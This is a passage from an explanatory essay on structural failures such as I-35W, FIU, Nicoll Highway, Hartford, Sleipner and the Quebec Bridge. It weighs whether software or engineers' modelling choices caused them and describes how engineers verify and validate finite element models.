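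Earlier work had added more load than the crew did. When the bridge fell, the thicker deck added in 1977 accounted for 13% of the force in the diagonal, and the new barriers added in 1998 for another 5%. But that force was only about 5% above the diagonal's design load, which properly designed plates would have held, and the stress in the diagonal itself was well within its strength.

A model with the right loads can still be wrong if it ignores the order in which the structure was built. Suppose a crew sets two 10-metre beams, each weighing 20 kilonewtons per metre, end to end across three supports. Each beam spans separately at first, so its own weight causes a bending moment of 250 kNm at the middle. The crew then joins the two into one continuous beam. The joint changes how they carry later loads, but the moments from their own weight are already there. A program that applies the weight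 to the finished beam gives a peak of only 141 kNm in each span and 250 kNm over the central support, where there is none at first.

The program's answer is correct for a beam that the crew joined before it carried any weight. If the beam was already carrying weight, the engineer has to analyse each stage of construction separately and add the results to get the real moments. The reviewer of the FIU bridge modelled only the finished structure, but the bridge collapsed at an earlier stage.

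### Wrong material behaviour: Nicoll Highway

Every model needs a rule for how its materials respond to force. Engineers know the rules for steel fairly well, but soil varies from place to place and behaves differently when it is wet.

An excavation for an underground railway in Singapore collapsed beside Nicoll Highway on 20 April 2004, killing four people. The collapse destroyed about 110 metres of the excavation and a stretch of the road. With a planned depth of 33 metres, it was the deepest excavation in the country's soft marine clay, according to the Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite*. Concrete walls had held back the clay on both sides. Steel struts across the pit kept the walls apart, and horizontal beams called walers spread the struts' force along the walls.

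The contractor's design program offered two ways to describe the clay, and the contractor used Method A, which calculates strength from the friction between soil grains. Soft clay is full of water that cannot drain quickly. As the clay deforms, more of the pressure shifts to the water, so the grains press together less firmly and the clay loses strength. The simple soil model in Method A left out much of this effect.

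Method A overstated the strength of the clay by about 50% and understated the bending moments by a factor of two, according to Richard Davies, an engineer who investigated the collapse for Singapore's Land Transport Authority. He gave these figures in a lecture reported by Tunnels and Tunnelling.

Simple soil theory shows why the wall was so sensitive to the clay's strength. Behind the wall, the clay pushes with a pressure equal to the weight of the soil above, less twice its strength. In front of the wall, below the floor of the pit, the clay resists with the weight of the soil above it plus twice its strength. The wall has to make up the difference at each level, which is

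(unit weight of clay × depth of pit) − 4 × strength.

For a pit 25 metres deep in clay that weighs 16 kilonewtons per cubic metre and has a strength of 40 kilonewtons per square metre, the pressure is 400 − 160, or 240 kilonewtons per square metre. If the engineer enters a strength of 60 instead, the calculated pressure falls to 160, so the real pressure is one and a half times the calculated one. Weaker clay below the floor also lets the wall bend over a greater height, which may explain why the moments were double.

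The results of such an analysis would have looked ordinary. The wall bends inwards in the usual shape, the struts are in compression and all the forces balance, but the numbers are too small.

The other error was in the connections between the struts and the walers. Davies found that they had only half the required capacity. The contractor had overestimated their strength when using the British steel code. It had also left out some splays, the angled pieces that divided a strut's push between two points on the waler, which raised the load on the connection by about 30%. Nobody then revisited the connection design. In its summary of the inquiry, *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), the Singapore government said that the design error and the changes on site together left the strut system "about 50% weaker" than it should have been.

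Lower in the pit, the contractor had also switched from plates to steel channels to stiffen the walers. Tests showed that the channels were about as strong as the plates but gave way more suddenly. On the morning of the collapse, a connection failed at the ninth level of struts, the lowest in place. The struts above took on its load until about three in the afternoon, when they failed too. The walls caved in half an hour later.

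Davies was asked whether the weak connections would have caused the collapse even if the designers had used the right soil strength. He said the design would have been much more robust, with thicker and deeper walls and much stronger struts at the eighth level, so the system could have tolerated a failure at the ninth.

David Hight, an expert appointed by the contractor, disputed that the two design errors made the collapse inevitable. The measured strut loads were much lower than predicted and had barely changed from when the ninth-level connection yielded to when the collapse began. He thought something must have set off the collapse, and suggested that the walls and the posts supporting the struts had moved vertically by different amounts and forced the connection sideways. He could match the trends in the measurements only by treating the layers of cement-treated soil in the pit as brittle,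 whereas most other analyses had treated them as ductile.

Hight's client had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and Davies's client, which owned the project, had reasons to prefer the other. The measurements don't show which is right, because both sides agreed that the trends in the strut loads were reliable but the values were not. But the trigger Hight proposed would have been enough only if the connection had little strength to spare. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* later used laboratory tests that became available only after the inquiry, along with a more advanced model of the clay. Its results were reasonably close to the measured wall movements and strut loads, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in modelling the soil.

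### Buckling, meshes and misread results

A linear analysis calculates the forces on a structure in its original shape. This works well until the change of shape starts to matter, as it does in a slender bar under compression. Suppose the bar has a slight bow of 10 millimetres before anyone loads it. As the push P approaches the buckling load P<sub>E</sub>, the bow grows to

10 ÷ (1 − P/P<sub>E</sub>).

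At half the buckling load, the bow is 20 millimetres. At 90% it is 100 millimetres, and in the formula it grows without limit as the load approaches the buckling load. A linear analysis of the same bar gives 19 millimetres at 90%. If the engineer draws the bar perfectly straight, the analysis gives no sideways movement at any load, just a modest compressive stress and a tiny shortening, both believable. To detect the danger of buckling, the engineer has to run a different type of analysis or compare the force with a buckling formula.

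Even an analysis that tracks how a structure deforms depends on the shape it starts from. Photographs taken years before the I-35W collapse showed that the gusset plates at the critical joints had bowed to the west. When the NTSB's investigators included this bow in their model, the end of the diagonal slid west at failure, as it had in the collapse. With flat plates, it slid east and needed a larger load. The investigators knew from the wreckage which way the diagonal had moved, but a designer working from drawings would have started with flat plates.

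A poor mesh can also produce believable results, as it did for the walls of Sleipner. Many programs average the stresses of neighbouring elements before plotting them. The plot then shows smooth bands of colour, without the jumps that might have warned the engineer that the mesh was too coarse. An engineer can test the result by refining the mesh or using a different type of element. For I-35W, FHWA modelled the joints with thin shells while researchers elsewhere used solid blocks, and the results were mostly similar.

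Even when an analysis is sound, people can fail to use its results correctly. In 1997 a Minnesota engineer recalculated the load rating of the I-35W bridge to include the weight of planned barriers. The lower of the state's two ratings for the south approach fell to about 34 tons, but nobody entered the new figure, so the official record stayed at 36. The omission did not contribute to the collapse, since the rating covered a different part of the bridge. The error at FIU was far more serious. The designers had a much larger force for the joint but used a smaller one.

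Engineers at Nicoll Highway misused the results in another way. The walls had moved further than the model predicted, so the contractor used back analysis, adjusting the model's inputs until its predictions matched the actual movement, as Silman's engineers had done at Fallingwater. The adjusted model then predicted larger movements as work continued, and the contractor used these as the new limits. The Committee wrote that a back analysis done to justify carrying on becomes "a treacherous contrivance". All the experts at the inquiry agreed that work in that area should have stopped, given the results of the second back analysis.

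### Why connections recur

All five failures involved joints. The gusset plates failed at I-35W, the failure at Nicoll Highway began where the struts met the walers, and the FIU bridge broke at the foot of a diagonal. Hartford had offset joints, and the Sleipner designers did not analyze the joint between the walls separately. Part of the explanation is that an idealized model reduces a joint to a point. The model can give the right forces in the members, as it did at I-35W, but it contains nothing that could fail at the joint.

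Engineers accepted rating programs that left out connections partly because they expected connections to be stronger than the members they join. The NTSB thought this belief probably explained the omission, which simplified the analysis without seeming to affect its accuracy. It knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse caused by badly designed gusset plates, but designers had mostly done the calculation for those earlier bridges. Their record offered little reassurance about a bridge whose designers had not, and nobody could identify such a bridge from its rating. Corroded gusset plates had also failed on an Ohio bridge in 1996 and nearly brought it down.

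Connections are also hard to analyse. Several forces enter a small piece of steel or concrete from different directions, and the stress varies sharply across it. Engineers often leave this work until they have settled the member sizes, and details then change on site for practical reasons. At Nicoll Highway the pit was curved, which made the struts difficult to fit, and leaving out a splay probably seemed a small change. A model that represented the connection as a point would not have shown the omission.

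Engineers may make mistakes in members just as often as in connections. When the NTSB asked 14 states about their bridges, 10 admitted approving designs that later proved deficient. None of the examples involved gusset plates. They included girders that were too weak and wrong assumptions about loads, and in most cases people discovered the error during construction. The model calculates a force for every member, and engineers routinely compare it with the member's strength, so a mistake in a connection is more likely to go unnoticed until the structure is carrying its load.

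Checking the gusset plates at I-35W would have been simple. The forces in the members were already available, and FHWA's later check only compared the forces across two imaginary cuts through each plate, one horizontal and one vertical, with what the steel could resist. In January 2008 FHWA urged bridge owners to include gusset plates when they rated this type of bridge. Two months later Minnesota closed another bridge, in St. Cloud, after inspectors found bent gusset plates. A consultant concluded that the plates had probably been bent since 1957.

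## Was the computer to blame, or the people who used it?

An engineer who blames a computer for a collapse may mean that the software calculated wrongly, that the model misrepresented the structure, or that people disregarded a result or warning they could have used. There is good evidence for the second or third claim, or both, in the Hartford, Sleipner and FIU failures, but nobody has shown that a program failed to solve its equations. In all three cases the engineers also overestimated the strength of a critical part. They made that mistake mostly outside the computer analysis, so it doesn't fit any of the three claims.

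Popular accounts often don't distinguish between faults in the software and mistakes by the people who used it. The forensic engineer Sean Brady attributes the Hartford collapse to over-reliance on software. He writes that the software introduced serious deficiencies into the structure, then that it relied on assumptions that did not apply to the real roof. But the designers decided to leave the braces out of the model.

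### The three claims in each case

| Failure | Did the software calculate wrongly? | Did the model misdescribe the structure? | Did people disregard a usable result or warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | No sign of it | Yes, it had no braces and put some loads in the wrong place | Yes, a sag twice as large as predicted |
| Sleipner | Not in solving the equations, but the reported stresses were misleading | Yes, the mesh was too coarse and skewed | Partly, since the checker had warned about the element shapes |
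| FIU | Not shown, though the low result is unexplained | Possibly | Yes, a second model's higher force and then the cracks |

The Sleipner failure comes closest to being a software fault, because NASTRAN's stresses were misleading and its handbook gave the designers a reason to accept the skewed elements. But the designers chose the mesh themselves, and could probably have got the right force from the same model by calculating it another way.

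A software fault remains possible in the FIU case but seems unlikely, since FHWA got about twice the force from a similar kind of model. Either way, FIGG had the LARSA result as a warning.

Brady argues that the Hartford engineers ignored the sag because doubting the computer's results would have meant doubting a purchase they had recommended. He says they had persuaded the city to buy an advanced analysis package by promising that it would save half a million dollars in construction costs. This motive is believable, and it would mean that they over-relied on the software more out of commitment than technical ignorance. But Brady offers no direct evidence of what the engineers were thinking. Their reported reply was that theory and reality always differ somewhat, which an engineer could equally have said about a hand calculation.

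### If the engineers had worked by hand

The computer made the Hartford collapse possible in the sense that, without one, the engineers would probably have designed a different roof, because nobody could solve a frame with hundreds of joints exactly by hand. They could have estimated the forces in the main bars by treating the frame as a solid slab, but that method also leaves out the braces. They would still have had to assume a bracing distance to calculate each bar's strength, and they could have made the same mistake. A more ordinary roof would have protected them best, because other engineers had already learned to brace one.

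At Sleipner, a short hand calculation would have given the correct shear, but the wall would still have passed its check because the code formula overestimated its strength by so much. Hand methods might still have saved the platform, because a designer working by hand calculates the steel at a few levels and usually carries the same bars between them. The stirrups might then have extended up past the place where the wall broke.

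The engineers designed the replacement platform by hand, and it worked. This is weak evidence for hand methods in general, because they already knew exactly which part had failed, and they also made the walls thicker and tested sections at full scale.

Hand methods would have helped most at FIU, where a truss resting on two piers is simple enough to analyse on paper. On the earlier guess that two-thirds of the load on the north pier came down member 11, the sideways push on the joint was about 1,270 kips, including the code's load factor, and the downward clamping force was about 790. The steel then has to supply

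(1,270 ÷ 0.9) − 790 = about 620 kips,

which takes just over 10 square inches of bars. FIGG provided 4.8. This calculation even repeats FIGG's mistake of using the increased weight for the clamping force. The result is well short of the nearly 18 square inches that FHWA's figures called for, but by the same formula it would have been enough for the bridge to carry its own weight.

### Petroski's argument

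The engineer Henry Petroski made the best-known case against computers in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). He told STRUCTURE magazine (2014) that a run of embarrassing failures, including the Hartford roof collapse and an airliner crash in Chicago, had made some of the public wonder whether engineers had their technology under control. He wanted a theme that would explain engineering at such a time, and chose the connection between design and failure.

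In a passage that Martin and Delatte quote, Petroski argued that designers who calculated by hand generally settled for a somewhat extravagant structure because refining every part took too long. A computer makes the refinement quick, so designers can give each part the least weight and strength that the code allows. This leaves little room for mistakes by the designer, the manufacturer or the builders. He concluded that such structures may be "marginally or least-safe designs", and gave the Hartford roof as his example.

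Suppose a roof has ten bars that must carry loads from 55 to 100 kilonewtons, in steps of 5. Leaving safety factors aside, a designer working by hand might size all ten bars for the largest load. A program can size each bar for its own load, which saves nearly a quarter of the steel if weight rises in proportion to strength.

Suppose every bar is 20% weaker than the designer thinks. In the hand design, four bars are too weak, but the ten together can still carry 800 kilonewtons against a total load of 775, so the stronger bars may be able to carry the load the weak ones can't. In the computer design, all ten are too weak, and together they can carry only 620.

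Hartford partly fits this argument, since the designers seem to have used the chords up to their calculated limit. But the roof was far from the lightest that would have worked, because tubes made from the same angles would have been much stronger. And an extra margin of 20 or 30% would not have made up for the tenfold error in the east and west edge chords.

*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) quotes an earlier researcher, Allen, who thought that safety factors help but are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". A safety margin can absorb a modest mistake, but people can make mistakes larger than the margin.

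Sleipner supports Petroski's argument better. The designers trimmed the walls to save concrete, and people on the project decided against requiring a minimum amount of steel at every level, partly because they trusted the analysis. But the pressure to save weight arose first because the platform had to float.

Petroski also argued that engineers need hand calculations and a knowledge of how structures behave to judge whether a computer's results make sense. Bookin' with Sunny's *To Engineer Is Human*, a reader's review of his book, quotes his warning that failures become more likely if people design more complex structures because they believe a computer can do what they can't. He reasoned that "the further we stray from experience", the less likely we are to think of the right questions. The Independent's *To Forgive Design, Understanding Failure, By Henry Petroski*, a review of a later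 book, describes him as still worried about complacency, design software and engineers' ignorance of their own history.

The FIU bridge is a good example of straying from experience, because investigators could find no other bridge like it. Norwegian Contractors had built eleven Condeeps before Sleipner, so it is a poor example. Sleipner's designers had changed some of their methods and details, but the kind of structure was familiar, which may have made them less suspicious.

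### Judgement, contracts and money

The opposing view is that these were ordinary failures of judgement and organisation that happened to involve computers. At Hartford the construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer on site. Martin and Delatte think that dividing the work into five subcontracts let mistakes go unnoticed and left people unsure who was responsible for the whole project. They recommend giving that responsibility to one person. Statoil cut the hours its staff spent reviewing the Sleipner design, and the firm that reviewed the FIU bridge cut its price and did not check the joints.

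The engineers of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907, made many of the same mistakes using only hand calculation. It was a steel cantilever bridge over the St. Lawrence River. In a cantilever bridge of this type, an arm reaches out over the water from each main pier, balanced by an anchor arm on the landward side, and the two arms over the water hold up a span between them.

Theodore Cooper, the bridge company's consulting engineer, recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet (549 metres), which would have made it the longest cantilever in the world. Griggs explains in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that Peter Szlapka, the designer at the Phoenix Bridge Company, did not raise his weight estimate to match when he designed the anchor arm. Szlapka noticed only when the finished steel was much heavier than he had estimated. Cooper calculated that the extra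 weight raised the stresses by about 7% and decided this was "not a fatal increase".

Cooper's specification had already used up much of the reserve of strength. It allowed a stress of 21,000 pounds per square inch under his standard train load, when the usual limit was 16,000. Adding 7% to the stress in a part already at Cooper's limit gives about 22,500, or 40% above the usual limit. So engineers could produce a design with little reserve even without fast, easy calculation.

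In August 1907, as the bridge extended over the river, some of the heavily compressed lower chords near the south pier began to bend. John Deans of the Phoenix company assured Cooper that one bend had no doubt been in the steel since the workshop, according to a letter of 13 August published by the Government of Canada. According to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, Cooper asked for exact measurements, but he and the company were at first inclined to think that the bends were old or came from knocks during construction.

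They had some reason to think so. According to ENR, workers had dropped and bent one of these chords in the storage yard in 1905. But Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector on the site, found that the bend in one of that chord's plates had tripled from three-quarters of an inch to 2¼ inches in little more than a week, which an old dent would not do. In the formula for a slightly bowed bar, the bow triples when the force rises from 70% to 90% of the buckling load. The formula is too simple for a chord built from many plates, but it shows why a growing bend is much more alarming than a steady one.

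McLure took the train to New York and convinced Cooper on 29 August. Cooper had him telegraph the Phoenix company to stop work and sent him on to its offices in Pennsylvania. The bridge fell at about the time he arrived, killing 75 men.

| | Quebec Bridge | Hartford roof |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated weight | Raised the stresses by about 7% | Made up about 7% of the load on the night |
| Weakness in compression | The bars tying the plates of the chord together were too weak | The braces did not hold the bars in every direction |
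| Warning | A bend that tripled in size | A sag twice as large as predicted |
| Explanation at the time | The bend was there before | Theory and reality always differ |
| Independent check | A minister proposed one but backed down | The city did not require one |

The engineers at Quebec had no computers, but many of the people involved trusted Cooper. Canada's minister of railways wanted another engineer to check Cooper's work and have the final say. ENR reports that Cooper, the bridge company and Phoenix all objected. Cooper was in poor health and never visited the bridge after work on its steel structure began. He later pleaded that his fee had been too small to pay for a proper staff. The officials who deferred to him behaved much like those in Miami, who decided their bridge must be safe because the engineer of record thought so.

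The Hartford engineers had a clearer warning than the men at Quebec. Their program had predicted how far the roof would sag, so they could compare that figure with the measured sag, whereas the men at Quebec had to argue about when a plate had bent. The comparison shows that engineers can make these mistakes without a computer, but a single bridge can't show whether computers have made them more or less common.

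### Evidence from outside the famous cases

Ren and colleagues reviewed 216 publications on how people and organisations affect structural safety, 103 of them about the causes of defects and failures. They report that, according to many studies, human error causes between 60% and 90% of structural failures.

These figures don't settle the argument about computers. Leaving the braces out of a computer model is a human error, just as it is in a hand calculation. A survey that puts both under "design error" can show that people usually make the decisive mistake, but not whether a program made it easier to make. Ren and colleagues think most investigations stop once they have found a human error, without asking why the decision made sense to the person at the time. An investigation that stops at "over-reliance on the computer" has the same problem, because the phrase doesn't explain why a competent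 engineer trusted the result.

CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) is a confidential scheme that receives safety concerns from people in the building industry and publishes them anonymously with comments from experts. Based on experience rather than a count of cases, its panel considers software faults relatively rare and errors in using software more likely.

Software faults do occur. A 2016 CROSS report described an error in a design package that the developer had not noticed but later confirmed. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) concerns wrong data for a steel section. Such an error is hard for users to spot because the program can solve every equation correctly while using the wrong properties. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) raises the possibility that old versions are giving unsafe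 results.

In another case, an engineer complained that a widely used program combined the loads on roofs incorrectly. It added snow and wind to the allowance for people and equipment on the roof, although this isn't necessary under the European code. Extra downward load usually makes a design more cautious, but it can leave the fixings too weak when wind lifts the roof. For example, if wind lifts a light roof with a force of 1.2 kilonewtons per square metre and the roof weighs 0.5, the fixings must resist the remaining 0.7. If the program also counted 0.6 for people who might be up there, that figure would fall to 0.1. The panel commented that designers should normally count no such load when it helps to hold the roof down.

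Misuse can be just as hard to see. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a house whose upper walls did not line up with those below, so a concrete slab had to carry them across the gap. To save time, the designer modelled the masonry walls as thin concrete ones. The program treated each wall as a stiff beam that could span the gap by itself, and so underestimated how much the slab would bend. The builders put in less than half the reinforcement the slab needed, and it cracked.

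The size of the error isn't surprising. For a rectangular section, bending stiffness rises with the width times the cube of the depth. If both are concrete, a wall 2.5 metres high and 0.1 metres thick is therefore about 100 times as stiff as a one-metre strip of slab 0.25 metres deep. When two parts bend together, the stiffer one takes most of the load. In the model, the wall was stiffer, but real masonry has little strength in tension and can't act as a beam like this. According to CROSS, modelling the wall as a row of columns with pinned ends would have been more realistic. CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes an engineer who found errors involving masonry walls in a model of another building.

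CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports in 20 years, and Livesey says the same problems keep recurring, including poor checking, communication failures and gaps in competence. Reporting is voluntary, and people may be more likely to report an interesting software problem than a routine arithmetic mistake, so the reports are good evidence of how errors happen but not of how often they happen.

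Experiments avoid this problem by giving several engineers the same job. Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015), in *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, asked 16 Swedish engineers to calculate the column loads and stability of a five-storey concrete building. The highest answer for the load on one column was three times the lowest, and answers for the forces needed to keep the building stable varied even more. Bürge and Schneider (1994), in *Variability in Professional Design*, gave 32 experienced engineers a fairly simple structure to analyse and reinforce, to see how much their results varied.

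One reasonable choice can change the answer noticeably. Suppose a floor rests on a row of three columns. The middle column carries half the load if the engineer treats the floor as two separate beams, but five-eighths, or 25% more, if the engineer treats it as one continuous beam. Several such choices, together with different estimates of the loads, can produce widely different answers even if no one makes an arithmetic mistake.

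The four FHWA engineers who modelled the FIU bridge, by contrast, agreed closely on the force at the joint that failed, though their answers for another joint differed by about 20%. They already knew the bridge's shape and weight, while the Swedish engineers had to decide which loads to count and how the building would carry them. The tasks are too different to compare strictly, but the results fit CROSS's view that engineers' assumptions cause more trouble than the programs' arithmetic.

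The threefold difference may overstate the danger in practice, because it compares the two most extreme answers and an office would normally check a preliminary design before anyone built from it. Still, a difference that large is more than most safety factors could cover. Fröderberg and Thelandersson advise engineers to write down all their assumptions, even the ones that seem obvious.

Neither these experiments nor the famous collapses can show whether computers have made structures more dangerous. Teachers choose failures like Hartford because they are dramatic and have a clear lesson. Engineers now use programs for nearly all structures, so nearly all failures would involve a program even if programs made no difference. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how many similar structures engineers had designed with and without computers, and how many of each had failed.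 Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of computers from the effects of larger spans, new materials and new building codes, which arrived over the same period.

### Who paid for the inquiry

Whoever pays for an investigation usually has an interest in its findings, as the city did at Hartford, and as Statoil and Norwegian Contractors did at Sleipner.

The Canadian government appointed the three engineers who wrote the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) and paid them $50 a day each. They attributed the failure directly and solely to errors of judgement by Cooper and Szlapka. They also found that the government and the companies had been right to place complete confidence in Cooper. This finding was convenient for the government, which had supported the bridge financially and had dropped its own plan to have someone check his work.

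The commissioners' other findings make it harder to accept that two people were the whole cause. They criticised the bridge company for not appointing an experienced bridge engineer as its chief engineer, which led to loose supervision. They also said that everyone involved had accepted the unsatisfactory specifications without protest, and that nobody had done the special tests needed to confirm the designers' judgement. The profession, in their view, did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. The weight error would have been serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been strong enough. The commissioners were therefore judging which causes to count when they decided that money and organisation had played no direct part, and other investigators could have decided differently.

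A finding is more convincing when it goes against the client's interests. LZA told the city that a second opinion, which the city had not required, would probably have exposed the errors. Statoil's inquiry criticised the project's controls and lack of independent evaluations. The NTSB had no stake in the FIU bridge, which is a reason to give its account more weight than FIGG's.

Few of the parties had much to gain from blaming software. CROSS's panel points out that the designer, not the supplier, is responsible for the output, so an engineer who proves that a program was wrong may still be liable for using its results. The idea that the computer was at fault comes more from teachers and commentators, who want a lesson that applies to other projects and have less reason to dwell on who hired whom.

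### How computers changed the mistakes

The evidence best supports a position between the two views. Computers changed the mistakes engineers were likely to make and the checks they were likely to skip, but they did not create overconfidence or tight budgets.

An engineer working by hand may make an arithmetic error on one bar and get the next one right. A program almost never makes arithmetic errors, but it applies any wrong assumption the engineer gives it to every bar. Such assumptions can also affect choices made outside the program. LZA thought the Hartford designers had chosen the cross-shaped bars, which are weak in bending and twisting, because they assumed that both would be negligible in a space truss. That assumption is older than computers, but an engineer can question it more easily when working through each bar than when reading a printout of the forces in hundreds of them.

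Programs also let engineers rely on strength they never check. The panel's comments in Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame* list several common mistakes, including giving a part stiffness against twisting in the model without checking that the real part can resist the twist. The model then assigns some of the load to twisting in that part, so the calculated bending elsewhere is too low.

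FIGG had several detailed answers to the same question and had to choose between them. Few engineers working by hand would have faced this problem, because someone who has spent weeks on one calculation rarely has a second to compare it with.

The Sleipner team still did hand calculations, but relied on a program to select where. The designer of the cracked slab did none, according to Livesey, although even basic ones could have tested the result. In the case Building Engineer describes, the reviewer did a very simple load calculation and found that a much more complicated computer analysis was wrong.

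## How can engineers show that their software and models are right?

A short load calculation can show that a computer analysis is wrong, but passing that one check doesn't make the analysis right. Engineers build the case for a model from several checks, ideally in this order:

1. Run the program on a problem with a known answer.
2. Refine the mesh of the actual model and see how much the result changes.
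3. Confirm that the forces balance, and compare the main results with a hand estimate.
4. Compare the model, or a closely similar one, with an experiment.
5. Write down what the model may be used for.

Known-answer tests and mesh refinement are forms of verification, and comparison with an experiment is validation. It helps to finish verification first, because errors can cancel. Suppose a test beam fails at 90 kilonewtons. The engineer's model overstates the strength of the concrete, so its exact solution is 100, but a coarse mesh lowers the result to 90. The engineer concludes that the model is accurate and uses it on the next beam with a finer mesh. The mesh error no longer offsets the concrete error, so the program overestimates the beam's strength.

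### The elliptic membrane

NAFEMS, which set the exercise on the Sleipner wall, also publishes standard problems, called benchmarks, for testing programs. One of them, LE1, uses a flat steel plate with a hole in it. According to *Stress Analysis of an Elliptic Membrane*, a worked example from the software maker COMSOL, the plate's outer edge is an ellipse 6.5 metres wide and 5.5 metres high, and the hole is an ellipse 4 metres wide and 2 metres high. A tension of 10 megapascals (10 newtons on every square millimetre) pulls outwards all round the outer edge. The plate and the load are symmetrical, so the engineer models only a quarter of the plate.

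The task is to find the vertical stress at the side of the hole, where the plate is narrowest. The target is 92.7 megapascals, which comes from a mathematical solution rather than from another program.

A hand calculation gives the average stress there. The tension pulls the top half of the plate upwards with a force of 10 times its width of 6.5 metres, for each unit of thickness. The two strips of steel beside the hole, each 1.25 metres wide, have to resist this, so their average stress is

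10 × 6.5 ÷ 2.5 = 26 megapascals.

Any sound model should reproduce that average, but the peak at the edge of the hole is more than three times as high. Hand estimates also depend on idealizations. A textbook formula for an elliptical hole gives a peak of 40, less than half the right answer, because it assumes an endless sheet and this plate is not much bigger than its hole.

NAFEMS specifies a coarse mesh of 6 four-sided elements for the quarter plate and a fine mesh of 24. Triangular meshes are made by splitting each four-sided element in two. Abaqus' *LE1* gives results for the same test from a rival program.

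| Type of element | COMSOL, coarse | COMSOL, fine | Abaqus, coarse | Abaqus, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple triangles | 33.9 | 54.1 | 51.0 | 71.3 |
| Simple four-sided, stress sampled at fewer points | 47.7 | 62.3 | 40.5 | 56.2 |
| Simple four-sided | 71.0 | 85.5 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Four-sided with curved deformation | 89.0 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 92.8 |

*Stress at the side of the hole, in megapascals. The target is 92.7.*

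Either program can reach the target or miss it by more than half. The simple elements do worst because their edges must stay straight between corners. Every coarse-mesh result in the table is too low, as in the Sleipner exercise.

Small details of the mesh can also matter. Both companies used the same number of triangles, but COMSOL split some of the four-sided elements along a different diagonal from the original benchmark, and warns that this can change the stress appreciably on such a coarse mesh. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 33.9 and 51.0.

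### Estimating the error that remains

On a real structure nobody knows the target, so engineers estimate the error from the way the result changes as the mesh gets finer. Suppose that halving the width of the elements divides the error by some factor r. If the fine mesh has an error of e, the coarse one has an error of r × e, and the difference between the two results is (r − 1) × e. Therefore

e = difference ÷ (r − 1).

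COMSOL's simple four-sided elements gave 71.0 and then 85.5, a difference of 14.5. If r is 2, the remaining error is 14.5 and the true stress is about 100. If r is 4, the remaining error is 4.8 and the true stress is about 90. The target lies between these two estimates, and r was actually about 3.

A third mesh lets the engineer measure r instead of guessing it, because the changes in the result shrink by the same factor as the errors. Suppose halving the element width again gave 90.0. The result would have risen by 14.5 and then by 4.5, so r would be about 3.2. The remaining error would be about 4.5 ÷ (3.2 − 1), or 2, making the best estimate of the stress 92. An engineer who needs only 5% accuracy could stop there. COMSOL's staff kept refining until their largest model had 935,810 unknowns, and the stress settled at 92.658.

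The method works only when the results follow a regular pattern, and results from very coarse meshes often don't. It fails at a perfectly sharp corner, like the one in the Sleipner exercise, because each finer mesh gives a higher stress there. The engineer also has to know roughly where the stress will be highest in order to refine the mesh in the right place.

### What a pass does not show

A program that passes LE1 can find the stress in a flat elastic plate when given suitable elements. The test does not involve buckling or cracking, so passing it does not show that the program can predict either. It also does not show whether engineers have made good choices in their own model, because the people who publish these results know the answer in advance and use a mesh that NAFEMS has specified. Even if the Hartford designers' program had passed every benchmark of this kind, their roof model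 would still have had no braces.

The new European rules for steel list nine main sources of error that verification should look for, according to *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis* (Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues, August 2026). Only two, rounding and programming mistakes, lie mainly within the software. The user has at least some control over the other seven, which include wrong input, a poor mesh, unsuitable elements and the wrong loads or supports.

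Hand calculation is useful here mainly as a rough check. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Control strategies for structural design* recommends thoroughly tested software for final calculations and hand calculators only for preliminary work and back-of-an-envelope checks, because people make mistakes when they key in numbers. This advice seems right for arithmetic, but a rough estimate is enough to expose an error as large as the one at Sleipner.

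### A prediction contest in Toronto

Comparing a model with an experiment is less convincing when the modeller already knows the result, as with the simulations of the Sleipner and FIU failures. A blind prediction contest avoids this problem, because entrants submit their answers before the test.

The University of Toronto held one for the 4-metre-thick concrete strip that Collins and colleagues tested to study the size effect. The strip represented a slice of a slab and was 19 metres long between supports and 25 centimetres wide. A jack pressed down on it until the part without stirrups failed in shear at a load of 685 kilonewtons.

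The organisers received 66 entries. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* that the predicted loads varied 15-fold, from 250 to 3,773 kilonewtons. Half the entrants predicted a load between 1.5 and 5.5 times the real one. Collins and colleagues describe them as experienced engineers.

Predictions from the building codes varied almost as widely. The 2014 American concrete code predicted 2,615 kilonewtons, nearly four times the real strength, because its formula ignored the size effect. Similar formulas may explain many of the worst entries. The Canadian code predicted 675, almost exactly right. That is less surprising given that Collins had helped develop the theory behind that code and his laboratory had already tested strips up to about 2 metres thick. The 2019 American code, which allows for the size effect, gives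 a safe but very cautious 394.

Cervenka and colleagues, whose entry the organisers chose as the overall winner, predicted 745 kilonewtons, 9% too high. They used a finite element program that models how concrete cracks. The organisers had told them the concrete's compressive strength, but not its tensile strength or how much energy it takes to crack, so the team estimated both from standard formulas. They point out that engineers usually have to do this in practice.

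After the contest, they repeated the analysis with elements from 50 to 400 millimetres wide. The predicted strength ranged from 646 to 906 kilonewtons with simple elements and from 603 to 784 with more advanced ones. A different but defensible mesh could therefore have raised their error from 9% to 32%. They had also changed a setting for how cracked concrete resists sliding, because lower values made some of the models fail differently.

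Elements of 100 or 200 millimetres predicted the strength most accurately, whereas for LE1 the smallest elements would have done so. Here the smallest elements gave realistic cracks but a less accurate strength. In this type of model the width of the elements affects how the concrete cracks, so refining the mesh may also change how the modelled material behaves. An engineer who kept refining until the computer ran out of memory would have got a worse prediction of the strength.

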